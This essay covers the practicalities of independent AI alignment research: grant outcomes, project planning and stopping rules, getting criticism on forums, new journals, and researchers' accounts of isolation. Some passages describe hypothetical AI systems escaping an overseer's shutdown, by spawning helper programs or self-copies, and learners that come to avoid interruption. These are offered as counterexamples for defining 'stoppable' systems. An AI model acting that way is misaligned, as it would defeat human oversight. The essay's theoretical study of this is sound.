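Records of who received solo grants and what they did afterwards could help settle the dispute, but no funder seems to have published them. The LTFF was best placed to do so, but in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) explains that she stopped requiring detailed public reports because the fund was overwhelmed with applications. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. She named several grants that she considered great in retrospect, including one to Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical agenda is also among Ngo's favourites, but these examples don't show how often grants succeeded. The fund later said it was evaluating its skill-building grants and expected to publish the results, but no such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

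Other funders of small grants have published follow-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* includes a grantee who began with statistics for clinical trials, switched to AI safety, worked at Anthropic and then returned to open research. But those grants cover many subjects, and the follow-up has no separate results for people working alone on alignment.

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the nearest thing to an outside check. Sempere searched the web and two forums for information about 23 of the fund's grants, worth about $804,000, at least two years after they were made. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and that 6 had fallen short, and he found very little information about the other 6. The share that met expectations lies between 48%, if all the unknown ones fell short, and 74%, if they all met expectations. The sample includes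 grants for videos and a community centre, and it excludes five grants that Sempere left out because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere at first treated a lack of public output as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who already had experience with what they proposed to do seemed to have done significantly better.

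He told a reader that individuals pursuing research had mostly done well, and that those who hadn't done well seemed to have less well-defined plans. But he warned that he might be calling those plans vague because he knew they had failed, and he had seen only the fund's published descriptions, not the applications.

### The default path

Hobbhahn describes how he thinks a solo project goes if the researcher does nothing special to prevent it. He calls the description a guess.

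Someone excited about alignment has an idea and writes a grant proposal. An evaluator with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and approves the grant. Neither of them may know whether the idea is feasible, since a specialist might have seen an obstacle that the evaluator missed. But the applicant, who has just received several months' pay, is likely to take approval as a stronger endorsement than it was.

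The first weeks go well, and then the researcher runs into unexpected obstacles that turn out to be more serious than they looked. A supervisor might propose a different method at this stage, or recommend dropping the idea. Researchers working alone tend to keep the idea and narrow the project to get around the obstacles, which feels like progress and means they don't have to tell anyone that the plan was wrong.

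The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher narrows it to one subquestion and finally makes some progress. By now the grant is nearly over. They write up and publish the unfinished work, and readers praise the effort and the preliminary findings. The researcher is privately dissatisfied and moves on to something else.

Hobbhahn doesn't blame people who end up on this path. He thinks it is common because every alternative requires initiative. Independent researchers have to arrange calls with other researchers, ask for a plan and set deadlines themselves, which can be frightening for someone who doesn't feel part of the field. Many people don't realise these options are open to them.

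Funders have done little to interrupt the process. In a discussion under *Review of Past Grants* about a video game the LTFF had funded, a fund manager explained that grantees submitted progress reports every six months, so the first report on a six-month project would arrive when the money had run out. The fund had sometimes paid in stages, and the manager wanted to tie more payments to concrete criteria, but agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. People on small grants will probably have to set their own milestones.

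### The plan, the promised post and the stopping test

Hobbhahn's first remedy is to write a two- or three-page plan before starting work. It should state the project's goal, how reaching it would help, the concrete steps the researcher will take and how the project relates to other research. Wentworth's page was supposed to show a stranger why a question deserved attention, and Hobbhahn's plan also has to show how the work will get done.

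Once the author can answer these questions reasonably well, they should send the plan to a more senior person. If they send it too early, they will receive criticisms they could have thought of themselves. If they wait too long, they may spend weeks on an approach that an experienced reader would have ruled out. Hobbhahn suggests sending a short message first, and sending the document only if the person agrees to look at it. Because senior people are busy, he would ask only whether the project is worthwhile and whether somebody working independently could realistically do it. If the person has no time, they may know someone else who does.

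The next step is to commit to publishing a post that answers the research question, whatever the answer is. "I tried these approaches and none of them worked" is acceptable. Some researchers object that nobody can plan exploration, because the outcome is unknown and everything may change along the way. Hobbhahn prefers to aim at a product from the start. Promising a post fixes the question but not the outcome, which makes it harder to switch quietly to an easier question. The post also gives a theorist some public writing to show for a failed project.

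Hobbhahn also recommends having collaborators, even if the researcher only talks to them for a few minutes once a month. He thinks joining a programme is almost surely better than working alone if its interests match the researcher's, and the programmes he lists include Refine, a small group for independent theorists. Some people have successfully set their own goals for years, including Steven Byrnes, who posts his plans and reviews publicly.

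The goals should also suit what the researcher wants to do next. Someone who plans to apply for jobs after six months needs evidence that they understand the frontier of their subject and can contribute to it. Someone who wants to stay independent for years needs evidence that they have a solid plan and can carry it out. Hobbhahn says that independent researchers have to produce this evidence themselves, since they have no university to award them a degree.

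Hobbhahn decides whether to continue a project by asking how likely it is that exploring it further would change the final decision, a question he borrows from grantmakers. He often realises early that a project wouldn't be worth doing even if it succeeded, and drops it.

Suppose, for example, that a theorist is inclined to abandon one approach for another. Two more weeks on the old approach would have probability q of correctly persuading her to stay, which would gain her the equivalent of nine weeks' work. The expected gain is 9q weeks, so she should spend the two weeks only if q is above 2/9, or about 22%. If she already knows that she'll leave whatever she finds, q is zero and she should leave today.

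In practice, the person estimating q has invested months in the project, and in theoretical work the missing lemma can always seem a week away. A supervisor could overrule the estimate. Someone working alone can get part of the same protection by writing down the stopping condition at the start, when they have nothing to lose by stopping. They can also make the opposite mistake and give up because the work is hard. One independent researcher who commented on Ngo's advice dealt with this by imagining a meeting between several characters, including an outsider with no attachment to the project or to earlier decisions.

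Stopping early need not ruin a researcher's standing with a funder. The fund manager who described the LTFF's reporting rules said that grantees who felt they had underperformed, or who wanted to end a project early, often contacted the fund about returning the money or using it for something else. The manager was reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had agreed in advance what counted as satisfactory progress.

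### A six-month theory project

Hobbhahn wrote mainly from experience of empirical research, where a milestone can be a working program or a finished experiment. Theorists may go six months without proving anything, so they need other signs of progress. Ngo has doubts about conceptual work, but he says that asking the right question is often more important than getting concrete results. His example is game theory, where asking what the best strategy is in a precisely specified two-player game was a large part of inventing the subject.

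The following project is invented. A theorist has a grant from January 4 to July 2, 2027. She wants to know what it would take for people to be able to stop everything that an AI system has set in motion, including any programs it has written. Her plan contains these milestones:

| Date | What should exist | How someone else checks it |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | A definition of "stoppable" and six short test cases | Two readers apply the definition separately and agree on at least five cases |
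| February 26 | A case that the definition gets wrong, and a repair | A reader confirms that the case really meets the old definition |
| March 26 | A written decision to continue or stop | The senior researcher who read the plan sees the reasons |
| April 30 | A conjecture about which systems meet the definition, and a statement of what would refute it | Another theorist spends a day trying to refute it |
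| May 28 | A full draft | Three people who agreed in January to read it send objections |
| July 2 | The promised post | It is public |

Each of these milestones requires something another person can find fault with, though not necessarily a theorem, because almost anybody can write a definition and feel that the month went well.

She first defines a system as stoppable if it halts when an overseer presses its switch. The two readers agree on all six cases, so she meets the January milestone. In February she thinks of a system that writes a helper program and halts when the overseer presses the switch, while the helper keeps running. The system meets her definition, but the overseer has not stopped the work.

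She repairs the definition by requiring every program the system starts to be stoppable too. Then she imagines a system that runs for one minute, starts a copy of itself with a new switch, and halts. Each copy does the same. Any copy would halt if someone pressed its switch in time, so the definition allows an endless line of them. But an overseer who needs two minutes to find the right switch will never catch up.

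Her third version requires one switch to stop the system and all its descendants within a fixed time. This deals with the copies, but a hospital that used the system to write its medicine-ordering software would lose that software whenever it turned the system off. She could exempt programs that the overseers have inspected and approved, but then the overseers would have to judge whether each program is safe to leave running. If they could do that reliably, they would have little need of her definition.

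After eight or ten weeks she has no theorem, but she can explain why three plausible definitions fail, and anyone who takes up the question later can start from there. She has also learned from the counterexamples what a good definition has to do.

In January she wrote that she would stop on March 26 if every version of her definition she had tried let something escape the switch, ruled out ordinary programs such as the hospital's, or relied on the overseers to judge each program. When the date comes, she may well think that so many failures suggest an impossibility theorem and that she ought to stay and prove it. She may be right, but proving it is a new project, which she can propose with its own plan and stopping date. She has 14 weeks of her grant left. She spends two writing the promised post about the definitions that failed, and asks the funder whether she may use the other 12 for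 something else.

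## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum: getting criticism without colleagues

Theorists who work alone usually publish on LessWrong and hope its readers will act as colleagues and referees. The theorist with three failed definitions of "stoppable" wants to know whether her counterexamples are right, whether she has missed an obvious fourth definition, and whether the question was worth ten weeks of her time. Commenters could tell her all of this, but experienced researchers don't comment on most posts.

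### How a post finds readers

LessWrong users vote on posts, and moderators "curate" a few for wider attention. Around the beginning of 2023, one user complained about the effects in the comments on *Review AI Alignment posts*, a request for LessWrong users to review alignment posts from 2021. The user thought people read a post within a couple of days or not at all, unless moderators curated it or it got a great many votes, and suspected that most voters had read little beyond the title. Academic papers gather citations slowly, and the user guessed that a paper's readership peaks some time in its first year. The user wanted the front page to favour posts that other posts had recently linked to.

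This is one person's impression, and nobody in the discussion offered figures. If it is roughly right, the problem is worse for theory than for most writing. The same user thought a busy researcher would need about a week to review a serious post, and by then most of its readers would have moved on.

The Alignment Forum is harder to get into. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, new members must first gain "significant trust" from existing ones, and the site suggests doing so by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. Having a job in alignment isn't enough. This suits independent researchers in one way, since they can earn membership through their writing and aren't penalized for lacking an employer. But newcomers first have to get the attention of established members. The user who complained about voting thought the forum's selectivity strengthened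 views that were already popular there, but admitted that having several of their own posts passed over had shaped this opinion.

### Why experienced researchers stay silent

Wentworth says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that posts get little criticism because there are too many to read and because explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work. An author can propose a bad definition in one sentence, but to refute it, a reader has to invent a system that meets the definition, check that it does, explain why the result is unacceptable, and then respond to the author's revised definition.

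Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who used to write a newsletter summarising the field, said in the 2023 discussion that he gave authors detailed feedback, but usually on papers and in private. He estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He guessed that his public reviews were of little use to anyone except the authors.

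Authors find the silence hard to interpret. When Adam Shimi asked for posts that deserved a closer look, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), several people nominated their own neglected work. Charlie Steiner nominated a speculative post that he still found interesting but that had never received feedback. Gordon Seidoh Worley nominated his summary of a paper he had published on choosing between approaches to alignment. Hardly anyone had engaged with the method, and he couldn't tell whether readers disagreed with it, thought it obvious or had some other reason. Another author did get responses, but some readers had misunderstood his post. He had written it to explain why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, and they asked him why he thought it was useful.

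The theorist can infer little about her post's value from a lack of comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of posts like hers are valuable, and that experienced researchers comment on 20% of the valuable ones and 10% of the others. If none of them comments on hers, the probability that it is valuable falls from 30% to about 28% (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.63)).

Now suppose she finds a reader who would raise a serious objection to 80% of worthless posts and 30% of valuable ones. If the reader raises none, the probability that her post is valuable rises to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 60%. If the reader does object, it falls to about 14%, but she also learns the objection and may be able to answer it.

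### Asking a particular person

Wentworth therefore advises authors to message an experienced researcher on LessWrong and ask for feedback. He says people are much more likely to give their opinion when asked. Shah's estimate suggests why this might work. A private reply takes much less effort than a public comment, and the person replying only has to make sense to one reader.

Shimi said that he, like many people, tended to comment on posts close to his own research, so a stranger who works on a neighbouring question is more likely to answer than a famous one who doesn't. But these readers may share the author's assumptions. One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted the common claim that alignment researchers already get enough criticism by sending drafts to their peers. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and hard to use, so authors probably ask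 for too little of it. Another participant pointed out that a critic can be useful without being a better thinker than the author, as long as they make different mistakes. An author who can find two readers should therefore look for one inside their specialty and one outside it.

The request should be easy to answer. The theorist could ask whether a system that copies itself every minute satisfies her second definition, and include the definition in the message. If she only asks "Any thoughts on my post?", the reader has to work out what she is unsure about. Wentworth's advice to put examples first also helps, because a reader who sees the endless line of copies in the opening paragraph can tell right away whether they have anything to say.

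Newcomers can also start by commenting on other people's work. Wentworth suggests leaving questions, disagreements and attempted summaries under the posts they read while learning the field, and says authors often reply. A newcomer who has correctly summarised somebody's argument is no longer a complete stranger when they ask that person for help. They have also found out, with little effort, whether they understand the work they plan to build on.

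### Proofs, definitions and the choice of problem

People can object to a piece of theory on different grounds. Suppose the theorist had proved that every system meeting her third definition halts within the time limit. A mathematician with no interest in AI could check the proof for a false step. Someone else might accept the proof but reject the definition, because a hospital that switched the system off would lose its medicine-ordering software. A third person might accept both but argue that a dangerous system would stop people from wanting to press the switch, and that she should have worked on that problem.

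Shah expected forum reviews to be mostly of this last sort, repeating old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing at all. He would find comments on the details more useful. Another participant agreed that forum commenters write a lot about importance and little about methods, whereas academic referees are supposed to cover both. Shah replied that referees in practice concentrate on the details. They can do so because their field already accepts the problem as important, and alignment theorists have no such agreement.

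The user who disliked the voting system had the opposite complaint, that commenters focus on one small claim and lose sight of the whole. Both descriptions could be accurate. A solo theorist most needs someone else to check the argument from its assumptions to its conclusion, and commenters can dispute a single sentence or dismiss an entire research agenda without doing that.

Longer debates about importance have not settled much either. Shah guessed that he had spent about six months arguing over such disagreements, and said it was hard to find approaches that made progress. Another participant recalled a series of public dialogues with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and thought the dialogues had changed many readers' minds but not the debaters'.

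In his answer to Shimi, Wentworth said that authors who were confident of a result should be able to invite readers to try to demolish it, and that a post that survived should gain standing. He didn't want every post to face such an attack, because exploratory work needs tolerance for incomplete ideas, which he said the forum was good at providing. He offered five of his own posts for attack. In one, he claimed to have captured all the key pieces of what "abstraction" means. A reader could refute that claim by producing a clear case of abstraction that his account left out, even if the mathematics contained no mistakes. He also said he would accept "true but not useful" as a valid objection.

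### The charge of insularity

Critics outside the forum say that its users mostly check one another's work. Transformer describes a small community whose members fund, employ, befriend and date one another, and argues that their ideas don't get enough scrutiny as a result. It quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who wrote on LessWrong that some established academics think people there are extremely confident about things they know little about. The article also says that the forum has historically endorsed some claims without enough support, including the claim that AI systems will be rational agents.

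Wentworth's work on markets supports part of the charge. Economists already knew the result he used against the coherence theorems, so an economist reviewing an earlier post about those theorems might have objected years before he did. But Wentworth found the problem as an independent researcher and explained it on the forum, so its users were not closed to the correction.

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that alignment researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write the papers, or were too busy. The first reason is a poor one for somebody working alone, who has no colleagues, but the second may apply to them most of all. One independent researcher in the 2023 discussion wished for academic collaborators who could teach them to write publishable papers,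 because it was too hard to learn alone. Another participant said that PhD students spend much of their first year or two learning to do this.

Defenders of the forum reply that conventional review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere because AI changes so quickly. This is a good argument for someone testing the latest model, but a weaker one for a theorist, whose counterexamples will be just as sound or unsound in three months. A long wait could still use up her funding.

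For theory, the stronger reply is that referees often don't know the field. Even a participant in the 2023 discussion who favoured peer review said that existing venues have few experts on alignment, so reviewers complain about side issues. The participant added that many reviewers put in little effort and that four months was a good turnaround. Overworked referees in computer science have since begun handing papers to ChatGPT, a practice condemned by ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. So a solo theorist may wait months for comments from a referee who doesn't understand the purpose of the work, such as why a definition of "stoppable" would be useful.

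### Volunteer reviews, 2021 to 2023

Shimi began one of the first organised attempts to fill this gap in February 2021, with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They planned to review many Alignment Forum posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. LessWrong's staff supported the idea, but the three ran the project themselves.

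Their first review covered a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could do with a trillion times more computing power. He had nominated it because it had drawn less feedback than he expected. The second, which Perret wrote, examined a research agenda by the alignment theorist Abram Demski. Both reviews summarised the post, identified the hypotheses it depended on and assessed its relevance to the field. This was close to what Shah said forum comments lacked, but each review took three people to produce. LessWrong's *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* later described the project as a round of reviews that Shimi had led. Nearly two years after the project began, the organiser of LessWrong's annual review was still asking how alignment reviews should work, so the official process evidently did not exist yet.

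LessWrong's annual review lets users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year, and the site has awarded prizes for good reviews. Users nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post praised its question but found its examples too entertaining to be informative.

The delay makes it easier to judge which ideas lasted, but the review comes too late to help an author decide what to do next. Early votes also steer reviewers towards posts that people already remember, so a post that nobody read in its first week is unlikely to benefit.

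### Refereed proceedings and a new journal

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, in Berkeley in August 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe their attempt to publish refereed papers from it. They received enough submissions, which had been a worry, and the quality was good. The first issue contained nine papers. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The process took more than eight months, twice what counted as a good turnaround elsewhere. The organisers called this "silly" and aimed for two months at most next time.

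For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own and explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. These payments came to about $850 a paper, according to *An Alignment Journal*, a post about the organisers' later plans. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference ended.

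One of the published reviewer abstracts discusses a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Demski wanted to know when such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. He first had to define a fair decision problem, roughly one that rewards or penalises an agent only for its decisions and not for how it reaches them.

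The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers might find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought the definition was probably the larger contribution. His most specific objection was to how Demski represents observations. Demski's framework treats two copies of an agent, one seeing red and the other green, in the same way as a single agent who might see either colour. This suits updateless theories better than theories on which an agent should revise its plans after looking, so the framework is of limited use for deciding between the two, as Demski acknowledged. Someone who only checked the proofs or only asked whether decision theory matters could have missed this.

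*Announcing ILIADIII* invited applications for a third conference in the series, to be held in August 2026, with 150 to 200 places, free tickets and help with travel costs for people who needed it. Riedel has also become one of two managing editors of a permanent journal. In September 2026, *The Alignment Journal* announced eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work the LTFF had funded. The journal was then considering papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. A donor fund has paid for its first year, so its long-term future is uncertain.

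The journal's organisers expect to charge authors nothing and to accept work from people of any affiliation. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. On one proposed scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. Solo theorists might therefore also earn money by reviewing. The journal will announce papers under review and let researchers volunteer to referee them, which might attract the interested readers who make forum discussion useful. Authors and reviewers may use language models but remain responsible for what they submit.

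The journal's editors will judge papers on correctness, insight and value. The standard for value is high, because a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Very speculative philosophy may have trouble getting accepted. A reader who asked about it under the journal's first announcement, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, conceded that reviewers would find such work especially hard to judge. The organisers said they were still discussing the scope.

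Theorists have some other new places to submit work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a special track on alignment in its 2025 conference, with 586 pages of proceedings covering alignment in general, not only theory (AAAI, 2025). The 2026 conference has another (AAAI, 2026). LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) announced a free journal whose subjects include decision theory and the philosophy of AI.

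The theorist's post on "stoppable" might suit the new alignment journal, whose editors say they want more negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. The editors decline research agendas without review if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so they would probably have declined her January plan. She would still have had to write to someone and ask for criticism at that stage, when it could have saved her the most time.

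## Two accounts of isolation and lost direction

Asking for criticism is harder for someone who rarely meets anyone else in the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Moehn, 2020) describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, a city in southern Japan. Moehn, who posts as rmoehn, had a bachelor's degree in computer science and, for family reasons, didn't want to move. He thought people in the field had treated him well, and he didn't want to discourage readers from joining it.

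### Five projects in four years

Moehn began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University. His first project, which was close to the shutdown problem, examined what happens when people keep interrupting a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards. The effect depends partly on the learning rule. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an interruption forces the system into one worth 2. Under a rule called Sarsa, the system learns from the action that actually follows, worth 2, and so learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Another rule, Q-learning, uses the 10 whether or not the best action follows. Moehn ran experiments and wrote up his questions about both rules.

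He also spent much of that year applying for jobs and internships at alignment organisations. In 2017 he took part-time work and began programming a planning method, hoping to persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research organisation. He didn't get the job, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

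Ought's program resembled HCH, an idea proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into parts and passing them to copies of themselves, who can divide the parts again. Christiano then paid Moehn to build another program of this kind. The money covered nine of the 48 months Moehn spent trying to enter the field, all between January 2019 and January 2020.

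For his last project, Moehn described 23 options and chose one about a training plan proposed by Christiano. In this plan, a person answers questions with help from copies of a model, the model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the process repeats with the improved model. Moehn wanted to study what happens when the person makes mistakes. He wrote analyses, but he also adapted code and ran experiments, so he was only partly a theorist.

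His results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to keep funding him. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund both rejected his applications. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely, so in March 2020 he announced that he was leaving.

### How a lack of contacts cost him funding

Moehn drew a diagram of what independent research requires and how the requirements depend on one another. Funding comes first because it buys time. A researcher can use the time to study and gain the knowledge needed to get results. Someone who lives far from other researchers also needs time and money to travel and form relationships. Results and relationships help persuade a funder to pay for the next period.

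Moehn thought he might have received a grant if he had known people who could convince the fund managers of his potential. But he would have had to travel to get to know such people, and he needed a grant to travel. The AI Safety Camp in Toronto accepted him for the spring of 2020 and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to live on from March through May, which would have been about $15,000 at his usual budget of $5,000 a month.

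He took responsibility for some of this. He had missed the best summer schools and conferences, and later kept a public calendar of events to avoid missing more. He also wasted time, and got that under control only in early 2020, when his funding was ending.

Moehn also doubted whether his research was useful. When he wrote software, he could tell whether it worked, but research always left him unsure. He thought more feedback would have helped, but getting it would have taken time and relationships.

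### Two later explanations

Over the next 14 months, Moehn added notes to his article and changed his mind about what had gone wrong. Two weeks after publishing it, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake had been to seek results and a job from the start. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 studying the basics of machine learning, he would have produced results much faster in 2019 and had a better chance of keeping his funding.

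In December 2020, Moehn thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, so that each project built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would have let him keep building relationships with the researchers there.

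His timeline somewhat supports the first explanation. His last project required machine learning, and he spent part of 2019 and early 2020 learning the basics. But this was the third time he had learned them, and when he left he worried about forgetting them again. He might also have forgotten what he learned from two years of study starting in 2016, unless he had a project that kept using it.

The second explanation fits the order of events better. Moehn's work on interruption and on planning had little in common, and neither led to a job. From May 2018 he worked on programs and experiments that grew out of Christiano's ideas, and Christiano was his only funder. But this is a single case, and even two years of related work didn't attract a second funder. Moehn had also changed topics partly to impress particular employers, which someone without a secure income may find hard to avoid. Neither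 explanation addresses the distance from Kagoshima to the places where alignment researchers met.

Moehn considered going back to part-time work while he filled the gaps, but after four years of doing what he thought he should do, he wanted to do something he enjoyed. He expected that to be software, operations or management. He coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp. His LessWrong profile now directs readers to projects that he and his colleagues sponsor through Ashgro, which handles money and administration for AI safety projects.

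### After a year at MIRI

A few years later, another researcher lost direction despite having much better connections. They had spent a year working with MIRI, full-time and on contract. By their account, MIRI held that its own research was hard and unpleasant, but that nobody else's had any chance of making AI safe. When the project ended, they agreed with the first claim but didn't know what to think of the second. They couldn't tell which research would help, or what evidence or argument would settle the question.

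They decided to read, think, write and talk to people until they understood why MIRI believed this and whether it was right. They knew this could take unlimited time, so they promised to stop and reassess at the end of September. When the date came, they still didn't know what to do next, but they felt that a little more thinking would be enough, and they set no new date.

They spent two more months listing the points the disagreement depended on, trying to make vague questions precise and writing dialogues with themselves. Their productivity slowly fell to nothing. They were embarrassed by how little they had done, so they no longer wanted to talk to people, and they began to dread sitting down at their desk. Unlike Moehn, who had trouble getting feedback because he lived far from other researchers, this person knew other researchers and withdrew from them after getting stuck.

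The September deadline might have worked if the researcher had also decided what to do if they were still confused. They could have planned to apply for engineering training if they had no answer by September 30. They did roughly this about two months later, when they stopped trying to decide which research mattered most and applied for almost anything that would teach them practical skills.

They later concluded that people should limit how much effort they spend on a view they find unconvincing before giving up. They still thought it good practice to understand an important view well enough to argue for it as its supporters would. But someone who is never willing to conclude that an argument makes no sense can only accept it or keep investigating it forever.

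### What a month in London changed

In January the former contractor flew to London for ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering. They easily worked more than ten hours a day and enjoyed it. They explained their half-formed ideas to other participants and to people in the shared office where the course was held, and sometimes found a better explanation while talking. Within a few weeks they had the outline of a research project. An Apollo Research researcher who worked in the same office spent a weekend helping them build a first version of the experiment.

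During the experiment they also found a question whose answer would help them choose between MIRI's kind of research and other kinds, something they had failed to do in the autumn. They credited the conversations and the relief of no longer having to decide everything at once. But they had also changed their city, timetable and type of work that month, and they had brought many notes from the autumn. A month of the same conversations might help less for someone who had not already spent months on the problem.

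Working with other people didn't solve everything. Through SPAR, a programme that pairs mentors with people who want research experience, the former contractor recruited a team of four. The team avoided thinking about questions that might force them to abandon much of the project, so they kept relying on wrong assumptions for too long. They could spend weeks adjusting the same code without noticing how little progress they were making. They also felt obliged to include every member's work in the final report, which made it harder to change direction. A supervisor with no stake in the earlier work might have found it easier to tell them to drop some of it.

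A second SPAR project went better. They gave each person a separate task from the start, had a clearer plan and focused more on the next milestone. During that project, they took a job in AI security at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Loneliness, missing information and nobody to answer to

People use "isolation" for three different problems. A researcher may be lonely, may have no way to find out whether their work is any good, or may have nobody to answer to, so that nothing happens if they miss a deadline or quietly change the question. Colleagues reduce all three at once, which makes the problems easy to confuse, but a solo researcher can have any one without the others.

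*My first year in AI alignment* is a theorist's account of 2022. The theorist had little trouble with loneliness. They had no regular research contacts, felt lukewarm about finding any, and cared little about reputation. They spent much of the year trying to work out what optimisation is, beginning with a four-week course project that kept growing. They listed three limits on their work: a lifelong problem with attention, no research partners, and no feedback on whether the work was any good.

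To deal with the attention problem, the theorist paid people to sit beside them during research, a technique that people with ADHD call body-doubling. Most were graduate students, who earned the minimum wage and did their own work at the same time. The theorist estimated that each extra hour scheduled produced an extra hour of research, and the only difficulty was finding people to fill more than 40 hours a week. For about a fifth of the time, the theorist also explained problems aloud to the student, as programmers do to find mistakes.

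The students kept the theorist working but couldn't judge the theory, so more companionship would not have told the theorist whether to spend several more months on it. Other people who heard the theory explained typically said "huh, neat". Nobody objected strongly, but nobody planned to use it in their own research either. In December the theorist tried a test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, which was to apply the work to other problems in alignment. If it had really clarified optimisation, it ought to help with them. The results were inconclusive, and the theorist counted this as some evidence against the work's usefulness.

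In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer describes struggling to put in hours on a project about the inner workings of neural networks. They first took this for a general productivity problem, but later realised that they didn't know how to begin the task. Their collaborator could have explained it, but they thought a cleverer person wouldn't need to ask. Weekly checks on their hours would probably have added pressure without giving them the information they needed. Eventually the collaborator handed over small, well-defined programming tasks, which worked and also gave him more time for the analysis.

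Having nobody to answer to can also make it hard to stop working, because no employer sets hours that give the day a maximum as well as a minimum. In *Job description for an independent AI alignment researcher*, which Moehn wrote for himself, he answered to "nobody", except in a sense to funders, mentors and people who gave him feedback. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* notes that nobody tells an independent researcher whether they have done enough for the day. It warns that people may feel guilty about taking a day off or a holiday, especially when they live on donated money.

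### Offices, writing groups and rules for stopping

The LTFF funded the two-month trial. The researcher spent the first month at home and the second at a desk in a local office for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. They reported that the office made a lot of difference. Other people made them take breaks, which were more refreshing with company. The researcher could also share frustrations and successes with them and get quick feedback. The second month may have gone better partly because the researcher had already had a month's practice, and some of the work consisted of experiments. After failing to win another grant, the researcher signed up to deliver food.

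Moehn's remedy was a remote writing group, which he proposed in *Looking for remote writing partners for AI alignment*. It would hold a weekly video call, with 15 minutes for each member. He took the idea from *The Craft of Research*, a handbook that recommends such groups mainly because people keep to a schedule more easily when they have to report to others. On the calls, members explained part of their research and answered questions, which Moehn thought exposed gaps in their understanding before they had to explain themselves in public. But the group shrank from four members to two, and he concluded that it was useful for some people and not for others. The remaining two worked on different topics, so each could notice an unclear explanation but was less able to tell whether the other's project was worth doing. The group started only five months before Moehn left the field, too late to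 help his funding much.

*Join my AI Safety Writing group* advertised a more recent group in April 2026, with plans for two-hour calls. Members would write silently for the first hour, encouraged by each other's presence, and exchange feedback in the second. The group welcomed fiction and poetry as well as research. Its organiser has not reported how it went.

Another theorist, who liked to focus on one task for days at a time, kept a log and reviewed it to avoid neglecting other tasks. A reader asked how anyone could tell whether such research was making real progress, which a record of time spent can't show.

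That requires letting somebody else see the work. A founder who in 2026 wound down a project to automate safety research regretted showing people so little of it. He had worked with two co-founders in turn but rarely thought anything was ready. When he finally demonstrated the program to a friend, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. A chatbot can review unfinished work at any hour, but its approval is poor evidence that the work is good.

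Experts can be wrong too, particularly about a person's ability. In the discussion under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, one researcher recalled a workshop in 2015 where a senior person told him he was probably not clever enough for alignment. He had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged him to continue, and two years later the one who had doubted him admitted being wrong. Another commenter wished they had given up on AI safety earlier and was happier in an ordinary machine learning job. Neither story shows how often such judgements are right. A solo researcher will probably learn more by asking an expert to find a mistake in a particular argument, because the researcher can check the answer.

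The software engineer's rough rule was to leave the field if they couldn't get a job in it and two attempts to get funding failed. They wanted to allow for a few failures without going on indefinitely. They eventually joined the UK government's AI task force. By the same rule, Moehn would have left in early 2020.

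## Steven Byrnes: yearly plans and reviews kept in public

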